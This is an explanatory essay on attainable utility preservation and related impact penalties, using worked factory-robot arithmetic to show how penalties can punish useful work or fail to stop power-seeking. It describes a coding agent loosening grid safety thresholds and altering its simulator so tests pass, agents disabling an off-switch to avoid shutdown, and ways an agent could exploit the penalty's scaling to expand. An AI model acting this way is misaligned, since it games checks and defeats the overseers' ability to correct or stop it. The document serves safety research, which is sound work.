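# Penalising power gained without penalising reward earned: how impact measures can separate the two

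## Reward, optimal value and penalties on impact

An impact measure is a rule that lowers an artificial agent's reward when an action changes too much compared with doing nothing. AI safety researchers proposed such measures because nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, and a general penalty on large changes might cover what the designer forgot. Some measures penalise the agent for gaining power, meaning the ability to achieve goals from now on. But an agent also earns reward by doing its job, and a penalty that doesn't distinguish earning reward from gaining power will discourage both.

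### Reward and value

These measures belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state s (for example, where a robot stands and what is on the shelf), picks an action a, and moves to a new state s', sometimes partly by chance. A reward function R assigns each action an immediate reward R(s,a). The designer writes R to describe the task, and it is called the primary reward when there are other reward functions. A discount γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward one step away is multiplied by γ and a reward two steps away by γ².

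The optimal value V*(s) is the most discounted reward an agent could expect from state s onward if it chose perfectly. Alex Turner, who developed the penalties described below, calls it attainable utility. The action value Q*(s,a) is what the agent can expect if it takes action a now and chooses perfectly afterwards:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V*(s')]

Here E stands for the average over the states to which the action may lead.

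Suppose a robot is at a workbench and γ = 0.9. Pressing a lever makes a widget and gives a reward of 1. Doing nothing, written ∅, gives a reward of 0. Both actions leave the robot at the bench. The best plan is to press forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so V*(bench) = 10. Then Q*(bench, press) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and Q*(bench, ∅) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Because V* measures how much reward the robot could earn, a robot that never presses the lever still has an optimal value of 10 at the bench. This is why changes in optimal value can serve as a measure of power.

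All of this treats R as the agent's goal. Turner has since called that a misconception about trained systems, because rewards shape their behaviour during training but don't necessarily become what they pursue. The mathematics applies to an agent that plans to maximise R, or behaves much as if it did.

### Why designers want a penalty

A designer can easily reward an agent for each widget it makes, but Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that it is hard to penalise all the damage the agent might do along the way. A reward function that counts only widgets gives paint on the floor a weight of zero, so a strong optimiser will spill any amount of paint to make widgets slightly faster. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an extreme case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent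 system ordered to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more everyday example. An electricity company has a coding agent maintain the software that runs its grid, and scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The company could patch the reward function after seeing this happen, but it could not list every such failure in advance.

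Marklund and colleagues also prove more generally that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed, outcome-based objective falls below a safety threshold that random behaviour would meet, unless the designer puts an impractical amount of information into the objective. The main theorem assumes that knowing the worth of one outcome tells you nothing about the worth of any other, which is surely too pessimistic. A second theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but they argue that the designer would still need to supply about as much information. They also show that an agent under the right amount of restraint can do better than random behaviour even with a poor objective. Their restraint acts on the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), whereas an impact measure acts on the consequences of its actions, but the aim is much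 the same.

Mistakes in R would matter less if designers could always fix them afterwards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, treat writing a reward function as a repeated game. In each round, the designers supply R, the agent optimises it, and the designers see what went wrong and correct R. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm in this game, but one that breaks an expensive machine does a great deal, because no later correction of R will mend the machine.

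Nobody knows the correct objective in the early rounds, so the agent cannot protect it directly. But a broken machine interferes with many objectives at once, so an agent that keeps its ability to pursue various arbitrary goals will often keep its ability to pursue the right one. Turner later told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that when he wrote the paper he had no formal explanation for this, only an intuition that abilities go together. For example, an agent that dies can do neither of two things, and an agent that becomes faster can probably do both better.

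### The penalty term by term

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, turns this idea into a formula. Besides the primary reward R, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, each with its own action value Qᵢ*. They need not resemble the correct objective, and in the experiments of Turner and colleagues they were random. The penalty for an action adds up how far it moves each auxiliary action value away from that of inaction:

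Penalty(s,a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ*(s,a) − Qᵢ*(s,∅)|

The agent then maximises an adjusted reward:

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ × Penalty(s,a) / Scale(s)

where Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ*(s,∅), the total of the auxiliary action values under inaction.

In an invented example, a robot has two auxiliary rewards, one for a clean floor and one for an intact vase. Under inaction each has an action value of 10, so the scale is 20. A short cut past the paint earns 1 in primary reward but knocks the paint over, which lowers the floor value to 4 and the vase value to 9. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7, or 0.35 after dividing by the scale. A more careful route earns only 0.9 and changes each auxiliary value by 0.5, for a scaled penalty of 0.05. Suppose nothing later in the task depends on the choice. With λ = 0.5, the short cut is worth 1 − 0.175 = 0.825 and the careful route 0.9 − 0.025 = 0.875, so the robot takes the careful route.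 With λ = 0.1, the values are 0.965 and 0.895, so it takes the short cut.

The penalty strength λ sets how much primary reward the agent will give up to avoid a given change. Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting it as the designer's belief about how wrong R might be.

The penalty is divided by a scale because the size of a reward function is arbitrary. If the designer doubles every auxiliary reward, the best behaviour under each one stays the same, but the raw penalty doubles. The scale doubles too, so the ratio stays the same. This version of the scale needs positive auxiliary rewards, and adding a positive constant to all of them makes the scale larger without changing the raw penalty. If the designer instead divides by the penalty of a mild reference action, neither doubling the rewards nor adding a constant changes the ratio.

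The absolute value penalises the agent for gains in its auxiliary values as well as losses. The paper's reason for penalising gains concerns shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that the designers will switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding somewhere in the factory would then raise its auxiliary values, since an agent that is off can achieve nothing. Penalising gains discourages the agent from hiding, which a penalty on losses alone would not do, and so the designers keep their chance to correct R.

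*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on this form of penalty. It keeps the sum of absolute differences from a cautious default action, but replaces the auxiliary action values with scores from any collection of overseers.

### One step of inaction

The penalty depends on what the agent compares its action with. If it compares with the state in which it started, it is penalised for changes it had no part in, such as the movement of a clock's hands. It could instead compare with the world as it would now be if it had never acted. Suppose a robot earns reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that leads to the rubbish. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step, and the robot does best to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

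Turner and colleagues use a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares acting with not acting from the current state at each step. The robot receives a penalty for the rescue only once, because later comparisons start with the vase already rescued. Doing nothing is never penalised, and the agent has no reason to undo its own work or to prevent changes in the world around it.

The fresh start can penalise an agent for preventing harm it has set in motion. Filan raised an example with Turner from a paper by Victoria Krakovna and others. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent shuts the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so shutting the door counts as a change and is penalised. Turner had no clean way to keep the benefits of the baseline without this fault. He also said on AXRP that some environments offer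 no real way to do nothing, such as one where the agent must always move forward and close off some path. He tentatively thought that a good inaction policy keeps the agent able to pursue whatever objective the designers may give it later.

A further weakness is that the penalty's baseline, Qᵢ*(s,∅), is the value of idling for one step and then pursuing Rᵢ perfectly, not the value of idling forever. Suppose the designers will shut a robot down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the robot stays on. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ). Idling for one step still leaves time to disable it at the next, and Turner and colleagues put the value of that at γ/(1 − γ). The difference is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ). At their usual discount of 0.996, the penalty for escaping shutdown is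 1 instead of 250.

Their remedy is to look further ahead with a model of the environment. The agent simulates two branches, one in which it takes the action and then waits several steps and one in which it waits the whole time, and compares the auxiliary values at the end of each. The robot is running in one branch and off in the other, so the full penalty applies. This method needs a model good enough to predict the results of waiting, which the one-step version does not need.

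### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

In the near term, the worry is side effects such as spilled paint and broken vases. Turner had a larger worry about very capable agents, which he set out in February 2020 as the catastrophic convergence conjecture. It holds that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because those policies seek power. An unaligned goal is, roughly, a reward function whose best policies do not do what its designers want. A catastrophe is an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. Competition links the two, because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with most goals, and an agent that gathers enough of them for its own goal leaves everyone else with less.

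The conjecture is worded with "tend" because it is about the usual reason for catastrophe and allows exceptions. A reward function under which doing nothing is best may be unaligned but harmless, and one that directly rewards human suffering is catastrophic whether or not the agent seeks power.

Thorstad disputes the wider argument it belongs to. He argues that the usefulness of power for many goals does not show that agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about fairness and other people. He adds that language models seem to understand instructions too well to make the mistake of Russell's machine. When he put the cancer case to GPT-4o, it refused to consider giving people tumours.

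The conjecture describes an agent that maximises a single reward function from which those other concerns are missing. The bank example is a weaker objection to that conjecture than to the assumption that real systems will resemble such an agent. GPT-4o's sensible answer in conversation is weak evidence about what a powerful optimiser would do when it could act.

A designer can use the conjecture without settling that dispute. If catastrophe usually results from gaining power, an agent with no incentive to gain power lacks the usual reason to cause a catastrophe. This doesn't prove the agent safe, because a tendency can have exceptions, but it gives the designer a target that requires no theory of human values. The agent should do its task without becoming more able to do it. Such an agent, if built to make paperclips, would use the equipment it has and would not build more factories or copy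 itself.

An agent usually gains power to do better on its own reward function, R, so Turner later dropped the separate auxiliary rewards and tracked the agent's optimal value under R itself. Turner had already suggested this as a special case of AUP in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018): "gain utility, while also not changing your ability to gain utility".

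## Why counting immediate reward punishes useful work

Once the agent's own reward function R replaces the auxiliary rewards, the penalty on an action depends on the gap between two action values under R. Turner's first formula of this kind, his equation 2, is

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ × |Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,∅)| / Q*(s,∅)

This is the full-value penalty. Because Q* includes immediate reward, the penalty counts it too, and that causes the trouble.

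For the robot with the lever, pressing had an action value of 10 and doing nothing had 9, so the penalty on a press is based on a difference of 1. But the press leaves the robot at the same bench with the same lever, so it has gained no power. The whole difference comes from the reward for the widget.

### Pay and power in one difference

Substituting the definition of Q* splits the difference into two parts:

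Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,∅) = [R(s,a) − R(s,∅)] + γ[E V*(after a) − E V*(after ∅)]

The first bracket, the immediate-reward term, is the extra reward the agent gets right away from the action. The second, the power term, is the change in how much reward the agent could earn from the next step on.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, drew the line in the same place when they defined power formally. Their measure, POWER, averages over many possible reward functions:

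POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s. The definition of POWER subtracts it because the agent has no control over the state it starts in, so that reward doesn't reflect any ability. The factor in front stops the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that offers a choice of two places to stay has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. One action seeks more power than another if the expected POWER of the states it leads to is higher. The power term compares actions in the same way, but for R alone.

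The subtraction matters because designers often assign rewards to states instead of actions. Suppose the lever robot earns 1 whenever it is in a state with a fresh widget on the bench. Pressing leads to that state, which is worth 10. Idling leads to an empty bench, which is worth 9 because the first reward is a step away. The immediate-reward term is then zero, and the widget's reward is counted in the power term, although the robot can do exactly the same things from either state. Subtracting each state's own reward leaves 9 in both cases. A designer who wants to separate immediate reward from power must therefore define R to reward actions, or subtract the reward for arriving in each state.

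The fault did not show up in the earlier experiments because each auxiliary reward depended only on the current state. An agent collects that reward whether it acts or idles, so the same amount appears in both action values and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A primary reward given for the action itself remains in the difference.

Agents could still stop working under those penalties, but for a different reason. In the small grid worlds of *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which also ended the episode. The agent could earn no auxiliary reward after that, so the scaled penalty was exactly λ and the net reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal. This penalty came entirely from lost future value, so leaving out immediate reward would not have changed it.

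Turner and colleagues later saw an agent freeze in SafeLife, a far larger grid game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. On one task, with a final penalty strength (λ) of 0.1, the agent earned 98% as much reward as an unpenalised agent and caused just over half as many side effects. At 0.5 it became more conservative, and at higher settings it stopped moving. The auxiliary penalty still left a range of strengths at which the agent did its job with less damage.

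### What the agent keeps

Suppose an action changes future value no more than inaction does, and pays at least as much. The power term is then zero. With a scale of 1, the adjusted reward is

R(s,a) − λ[R(s,a) − R(s,∅)] = (1 − λ)R(s,a) + λR(s,∅)

If idling earns no reward, the penalty works like an income tax at rate λ. At λ = 0.5, the lever robot keeps half of the reward of 1 it earns for each press. Below λ = 1, the penalty takes the same share of every job's reward, so it doesn't change which job is most rewarding. At λ = 1, the robot gains nothing from any job, and above 1 each widget leaves it worse off than idling, so it stops working. If the robot also earns 0.2 for idling, perhaps because someone has to watch the bench, a press is worth 0.6 at λ = 0.5, but the robot still stops working above λ = 1. Raising λ therefore doesn't improve honest work, and eventually stops it.

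Turner wrote in 2020 that the agent was being penalised for "all of its additional reward". This is exactly right when the agent can earn a reward repeatedly without changing its future value, as it can by pressing the lever. It overstates the penalty when the agent can collect a reward only once, because collecting it lowers future value, which offsets part of the penalty.

### A factory with room for a second machine

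A penalty that falls on useful work might still be worth using if it penalised expansion much more heavily. We can test this with a factory robot that has one machine and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Pressing the machine's button gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing else. Building a second machine takes one step and gives 0. With two machines, each press gives 2. Doing nothing always gives 0 and leaves the factory as it is.

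With two machines the robot does best to press forever, so V*(two) = 20. With one machine, pressing forever is worth 10, but building first is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so V*(one) = 18. That holds even if the robot never builds. The action values with one machine follow:

| Action | Q* | Pay term | Power term | Penalty before λ and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 16.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press | 17.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
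| Build | 18 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Building has a larger penalty than pressing, as it should. The robot builds only once but presses at every step, so the designer has to compare whole plans.

Without scaling, a robot that presses forever with one machine keeps 1 − λ at each step, worth 10(1 − λ) in all. A robot that expands loses 1.8λ at the first step and then keeps 2(1 − λ) from each press, so its plan is worth 18(1 − λ) − 1.8λ. The results for three strengths are:

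| λ | Press forever | Build, then press | Do nothing | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8.1 | 0 | Expand |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 | Work without expanding |
| 1.1 | −1 | −3.78 | 0 | Do nothing |

The penalty takes the same share of earnings under both working plans. Expansion incurs a single extra loss of 1.8λ, but it also brings 8 more reward, of which the robot keeps 8(1 − λ). The loss is larger only when λ exceeds 8/9.8, or about 0.82, so the robot works without expanding for λ between about 0.82 and 1. To make expansion unattractive, the designer therefore has to take more than four fifths of the reward for ordinary work.

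A robot in that window has little reason to work. At λ = 0.9, it keeps a tenth of the reward it earns. If it learned its action values from experience and estimated the value of pressing at 17.4 instead of 17.2, an error of about 1%, the penalty on a press would be 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. This exceeds the reward for pressing, so the robot would idle.

Turner's equation 2 also divides the penalty by Q*(s,∅), which is 16.2 with one machine and 18 with two. With this change, there is no longer any range of λ in which the robot works but doesn't expand. Pressing forever is now worth 10(1 − λ/16.2). If the robot expands, the penalty for building is 1.8λ/16.2, or about 0.11λ, and the penalties on its later presses total λ. Its plan is therefore worth about 18 − 1.11λ, which is 18(1 − λ/16.2).

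The two expressions differ only in the 10 and the 18. Below λ = 16.2, expanding is worth 1.8 times as much as working with one machine. At 0.67, the default λ in *Conservative Agency*, expanding is worth about 17.3 and working with one machine about 9.6. Above 16.2, both are worse than idling. No penalty strength makes the robot work without expanding, which fits Victoria Krakovna's later objection that such an agent would either do nothing or simply optimise its reward.

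The window closes because the scale rises with the robot's power. Each unit of reward carries a penalty of λ/16.2 with one machine and λ/18 with two. Over the 18 units of discounted reward that the robot earns after expanding, this difference reduces the penalty by 0.11λ, which exactly offsets the penalty for building. The tie does not depend on the second machine doubling output. If each press gave a reward of 3 after expansion, both plans would reach zero at λ = 24.3, and expansion would be the better plan at any lower λ. In a more complicated factory, the reduction need not exactly match the penalty for building, but dividing by the value of inaction still makes the penalty lighter for a more powerful agent.

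Counting immediate reward can also hide part of a gain in power. Suppose building the second machine reduces immediate reward by 1. V*(one) falls to 17, so the power term for building is 0.9 × (20 − 17) = 2.7. The immediate-reward term is −1, so the penalty before λ and scaling is only 1.7. The robot has given up reward to gain power, and the formula lowers its penalty as a result. Gaining power often requires giving up reward at first, so this is a serious fault in a measure meant to discourage it.

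### Keeping the reward for the task intact

Training methods for language-model agents face a related problem. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) give an agent one reward for completing its task and a separate penalty for particular acts along the way, such as phoning someone outside business hours or running a destructive command. They choose acts that the agent can avoid without changing whether the task succeeds, so the penalty never falls on success itself.

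They tested this on TerminalBench, where an agent works through shell commands in a real file system. Training on the outcome alone led to 3.71 harmful actions per episode, and their method reduced this to 0.66. The small model they used completed about a tenth of the tasks under either method, and the difference in success was within the noise. But its productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per episode, so it didn't reduce harm by becoming passive.

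In a separate test, Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and trained on the penalty alone. Task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. They call this the inaction trap. A full-value penalty with λ = 1 and no scaling creates much the same problem for the factory robot. R still rewards each press, but the penalty cancels the entire reward, so the robot has no reason to press.

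Their method needs rules that specify which acts are bad. Turner's correction is meant to achieve the same separation without such rules, by dropping the immediate reward term and penalising only the change in future value.

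## Penalising only gains in future value

Turner's equation 3 drops the immediate-reward term and keeps the power term. The penalty now compares the optimal value the agent can expect after acting with the optimal value it can expect after idling:

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ × |E V*(after a) − E V*(after ∅)| / Q*(s,∅)

He then changed the scale (equation 4) and stopped penalising losses (equation 5). A designer could make any of these changes without the others, but some are harmful when made alone.

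### Dropping immediate reward

The factory robot has an optimal value of 18 with one machine and 20 with two. Whether it presses or idles, it still has one machine at the next step, so the raw penalty (before λ and scaling) on a press is 18 − 18 = 0. The raw penalty on building is 20 − 18 = 2. Under the full-value penalty, the raw penalty on building was 1.8 because Q* discounts the future by one step.

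Without scaling, pressing forever with one machine is worth the full 10 at any penalty strength. Building and then pressing is worth 18 − 2λ, since the robot incurs the penalty once and keeps everything it earns later. Expanding is therefore better when λ is below 4, and working without expanding is better at any λ above that. Under the full-value penalty, working without expanding was the best plan only when λ was between about 0.82 and 1.

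Equation 3 divides by Q*(s,∅), which reduces the penalty for building to 2λ/16.2 and raises the threshold to 64.8. A threshold this large is inconvenient, but no setting worked under equation 2.

Equation 3 also stops the robot from reducing its penalty for gaining power by giving up immediate reward. If building lowers immediate reward by 1, the raw penalty is 20 − 17 = 3, whereas the full-value penalty was only 1.7.

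In practice λ still has an upper limit, because a learning robot estimates its values imperfectly. If it overestimates by 1% what it can earn after any press, the raw penalty on a press is 0.18 with one machine and 0.2 with two. Such a robot works without expanding only when λ is between 4 and about 5.6, and above that it idles.

The penalty tracks the agent's ability to earn R, which may be the wrong ability to track because the agent maximises the adjusted reward. Turner answers that the adjusted reward is R minus something that is never negative, so the most adjusted reward an agent can expect from any state is at most V*. Keeping V* down therefore limits what the agent can gain, but only loosely, because the adjusted value can still rise until it reaches V*.

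### Ignoring losses

Some rewards can be collected only once. Suppose a robot can take a prize worth 1, now or at any later step, and can earn nothing else. With γ = 0.9, taking it now is worth 1 and idling for a step is worth 0.9, so the raw full-value penalty for taking it is 0.1. The penalty is small because the loss of future value nearly cancels the reward of 1.

Equation 3 removes the reward from this sum but keeps the loss. The robot can expect 0 after taking the prize and 1 after idling, so the raw penalty is 1, ten times what it was with immediate reward included. Without scaling, the robot leaves the prize alone whenever λ is above 1, whereas stopping the factory robot from expanding took a λ above 4. Many ordinary jobs, such as delivering a particular parcel, offer one-off rewards of this kind.

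The remedy is to count only increases, by replacing the absolute value with

max(E V*(after a) − E V*(after ∅), 0)

Taking the prize lowers future value, so its penalty is now 0 at any strength.

Turner's second reason for ignoring losses was to leave the agent free to follow cautious plans, which often give up future value. If the factory robot handed back the parts for a second machine and could never get more, its optimal value would fall from 18 to 10. The absolute version would penalise it for giving up the means to expand.

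The case for penalising losses as well as gains is much stronger when the penalty uses auxiliary rewards. A fall in the clean-floor value may mean that the robot has spilled paint, which it has no other reason to avoid. Overman and Bayati add that penalising absolute change helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve specific capabilities. But when the penalty tracks R itself, the agent usually has enough reason to avoid losing future value, because the loss would harm its own prospects.

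### Scaling by the cost of inaction

The last change is to the scale. The increase-only penalty, Turner's equation 5, is

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ × max(E V*(after a) − E V*(after ∅), 0) / (V*(s) − Q*(s,∅))

The new denominator is what the agent would lose, measured by R, if it idled for one step instead of taking its best action. When idling is the best action, the denominator is zero, and Turner has the agent do nothing.

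He made the change partly because the old denominator reduces the penalty for powerful agents, as it did in the factory. He also thought equal gains in attainable utility were not equally worrying. An agent might go from 50% to 90% of the maximum by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but going from 90% to 99% probably means taking power away from people. His last reason was that a superintelligent agent's optimal value may hardly change whatever it does. Even locking it in a box barely lowers that value, so a penalty on absolute changes would be close to zero.

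In the factory, the cost of inaction with one machine is 18 − 16.2 = 1.8. The penalty for building is 2λ/1.8, or about 1.11λ, and the robot works without expanding when λ is above 7.2. The versions compare as follows:

| Penalty | Press | Build | λ for work without expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-value, unscaled | λ | 1.8λ | about 0.82 to 1 |
| Full-value (equation 2) | 0.06λ | 0.11λ | none |
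| Future-value, unscaled | 0 | 2λ | above 4 |
| Future-value (equation 3) | 0 | 0.12λ | above 64.8 |
| Increase-only (equation 5) | 0 | 1.11λ | above 7.2 |

The new scale is also a difference between two action values, so adding a constant to every reward leaves it unchanged. If the designer adds 10 to each reward in the factory, including the reward for idling, Q*(s,∅) rises from 16.2 to 116.2 and the penalty under equation 3 shrinks to about a seventh of its size. Under equation 5 it stays the same. Doubling the rewards doesn't change the penalty either, but it doubles what the robot earns, so the designer would have to double λ to keep the penalty in proportion.

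This scale makes sense only if the penalty ignores losses. The robot with the prize gives up only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 by doing nothing. Equation 4, which uses the new scale but still counts losses, gives a penalty of λ × 1/0.1 = 10λ for taking the prize. The robot would refuse it at any λ above 0.1.

Turner noted that the penalty in equation 5 is generally no more than λ. More exactly, it is at most λ/γ for any action that gives at least as much immediate reward as idling, which is why the penalty for building is 1.11λ. The penalty can exceed λ/γ if an action gives less immediate reward than idling. If building gave 1 less, for example, its penalty would be 3λ/1.7, or about 1.76λ.

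When the agent's best action gives no extra immediate reward, the penalty is exactly λ/γ, however small the gain in future value. With the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used in their experiments, that is λ/0.996. In a factory where the only possible improvement is to spend a step oiling the machine, which raises output by 1%, oiling is the best action and gets this penalty. Building a second machine in the original factory gets the same penalty, although it doubles output. Turner wanted the penalty to stay significant when changes in value are small, and it does, but a λ high enough to stop expansion will also stop the robot from oiling its machine.

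A commenter raised a different problem with the denominator. If the best action at some step is extremely good, the agent would lose a lot of value by doing nothing, so the denominator is large and the penalty for any other action that increases future value is small. The agent then has a reason to concentrate its gains in such steps, and even to give up a large reward so that a gain in power is penalised only lightly. The commenter imagined an agent that gives up the chance to colonise distant galaxies and gains total control over the Milky Way.

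In the factory example, suppose λ = 8, so that the robot would normally work without expanding. A customer now offers an order that gives a reward of 4 if the robot fills it at this step and lapses otherwise. Filling it is the best action under R, worth 4 + 16.2 = 20.2, so the value lost by doing nothing rises from 1.8 to 4. The penalty for building is divided by this loss, so it falls from about 8.9 to 2 × 8/4 = 4. If the robot fills the order and then presses forever, it gets 4 + 9 = 13. If it ignores the order and builds, it gets 18 − 4 = 14. The robot therefore turns down the order and expands, because the offer has reduced the penalty for expanding.

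Turner replied that what matters is whether there is a wide gap between the penalty strength that stops catastrophic plans and the strength that still allows reasonable ones. He expected one because he thought reasonable plans would often earn at least a fifth of the maximum reward. He added that the designer can bound each reward between 0 and 1, which would rule out enormous single rewards.

The first part of his reply holds in this factory. With λ above about 10.1, no order that lapses at once makes the robot expand, because any order large enough to make the penalty for building small is worth more than the expansion. The bound on rewards helps less than it seems to, because the denominator compares long-run values. Even with rewards between 0 and 1, the denominator can approach 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at a discount of 0.996.

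The same commenter complained that choices like this were ad hoc, and that the penalty need not even be proportional to λ. Turner thought that the changes other than the denominator followed directly from the aim of doing a task without becoming more able to do it. He had chosen the denominator by asking what rescaling would make sense in many situations and be hard to game.

Turner thought a random action would serve just as well as the inaction baseline, and that trouble would arise only if the baseline systematically helped the agent to gain value. If the factory robot's default were to build, for example, building would have no penalty. Suppose instead that the baseline is the average result of idling, pressing or building with equal probability. The raw penalty for building falls from 2 to about 1.33, but the baseline figure it is divided by falls proportionally more, from 1.8 to about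 0.87. The scaled penalty therefore rises to about 1.54λ, and the robot stops expanding at λ = 5.2, so Turner's view holds in this case.

### Where immediate reward ends

Equation 3 leaves out only the reward for the current action. As in the lever robot example, a reward attached to the state the agent reaches counts as future value, so whether a reward counts as immediate depends on how the designer writes R.

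If R depends only on the state, R(s,a) − R(s,∅) is always 0, so dropping it changes the penalty only by removing the factor of γ from the difference in V*. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the same relation for auxiliary rewards that depend on the state, where the penalty is an estimate of λγ times the average gap in optimal value between acting and idling.

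Suppose the designer rewards the factory robot for being in a state with fresh widgets, at 1 per widget, instead of for pressing them. The robot's optimal value is then 16.2 with one machine and an empty bench, 17.2 with one machine and a fresh widget, and 18 with two machines and an empty bench. Compared with idling, pressing has a raw future-value penalty of 1 and building has a penalty of 1.8. The full-value formula gave the same raw penalties when R rewarded actions. The robot therefore works without expanding only when λ is between about 0.73 and 0.9, and equation 3 no longer has an advantage over the full-value formula.

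Reinforcement learning researchers usually treat the two ways of writing a reward as interchangeable. In Exercise 17.6 of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig have students convert a reward that depends on the state, action and outcome into one that depends on the state and action, and then into one that depends on the state alone. Both steps preserve the best policies, but the conversion changes the future-value penalty because it moves reward from the action into the value of what follows.

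The time step assigned to a reward is a convention. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, assigns the reward for an action to the next time step, because the reward and the next state arrive together. It notes that assigning the reward to the action's own step is also common. The choice doesn't matter as long as the designer keeps that reward out of V*(s').

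The formal measure POWER avoids the problem by subtracting the current state's own reward. A designer with a state-based R can do the same by comparing E[V*(s') − R(s')] after acting and after idling. In the factory, this gives 16.2 for both pressing and idling, and 18 for building, so pressing again has no penalty and building has a raw penalty of 1.8.

But POWER averages over many reward functions, while the future-value penalty uses only R. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends heavily on which reward functions it averages over. If the only one is a reward for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. The penalty always uses a single reward function, so an agent whose R rewarded being shut down would register as gaining power when it switched itself off.

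Using a single goal also has an advantage. A commenter on Edouard Harris's experiments with POWER described a machine that is superhumanly good at making paperclips and poor at everything else. Its power would look low when averaged over many goals, but a penalty based on its own reward function would register each increase in its ability to make paperclips.

Both measures depend on how heavily the agent discounts the future. When Harris computed POWER in a maze, a short-sighted agent had about the same POWER at every junction, because only nearby options mattered to it. For a far-sighted agent, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the centre. Moving from an outer junction to a central one would count as a gain for the far-sighted agent, but hardly at all for the short-sighted one.

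### Harm within a single step

Because immediate reward is exempt, the agent can earn any amount of it in one step without a penalty. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that the exemption is safe only if pursuing R one step at a time is safe.

Suppose the factory robot can run its machine so hard that it earns 12 at once but wrecks the factory for good. Without a penalty, the robot would expand the factory instead, because expanding is worth 18. Under the unscaled increase-only penalty, expanding is worth 18 − 2λ and steady work is worth 10. Wrecking the factory is still worth 12, because it gains no future value and so incurs no penalty. When λ is above 3, expanding is worth less than 12, so the robot wrecks the factory.

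A penalty that counted losses would have prevented this, since wrecking the factory lowers future value by 18. An agent already has a reason to protect its future value, but a large enough immediate reward can outweigh that reason.

The designer decides how much an agent can do in one step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that time steps need not be fixed intervals, and that an action can be anything from setting a motor's voltage to deciding whether to go to graduate school. A robot arm that acts many times a second can do little within one exempt step, but an agent whose single action is a year's business plan could gain a lot of power and use it before the penalty makes any comparison. Shorter steps reduce this danger, but they also move more of the reward for a job into the future, so the agent may incur penalties before finishing it.

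### Gains that the agent could still make later

The factory robot can earn 10 with one machine and 20 with two, yet the raw penalty for building is only 2. The comparison has the robot idle for only one step, after which the optimal plan is to build. The value of 18 with one machine therefore already includes most of the benefit of the second.

This limits the penalty on any gain that stays available. If an agent can idle and still reach a state s' one step later, without negative rewards on the way, then idling leaves it with at least γV*(s'). The raw penalty for going there now is therefore at most (1 − γ)V*(s'), which is 0.1 × 20 = 2 in the factory. Similarly, Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards.

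The limit matters more when the agent is far-sighted. At a discount of 0.996, the factory is worth 498 with one machine and 500 with two, so the raw penalty for building is still 2. But pressing forever with one machine is worth only 250. Without scaling, λ must exceed 124 to stop the robot from expanding, compared with 4 before. Equation 5 raises the threshold to about 247.

Avoiding shutdown is the most serious case. In the off-switch example from Turner and colleagues, the one-step comparison made the penalty far too small, and replacing the auxiliary reward with R does not fix this. If the lever robot has two steps to disable its off-switch and γ = 0.9, its future value is 10 after disabling the switch and 9 after idling, because it can still disable it at the second step. The difference is 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 10.

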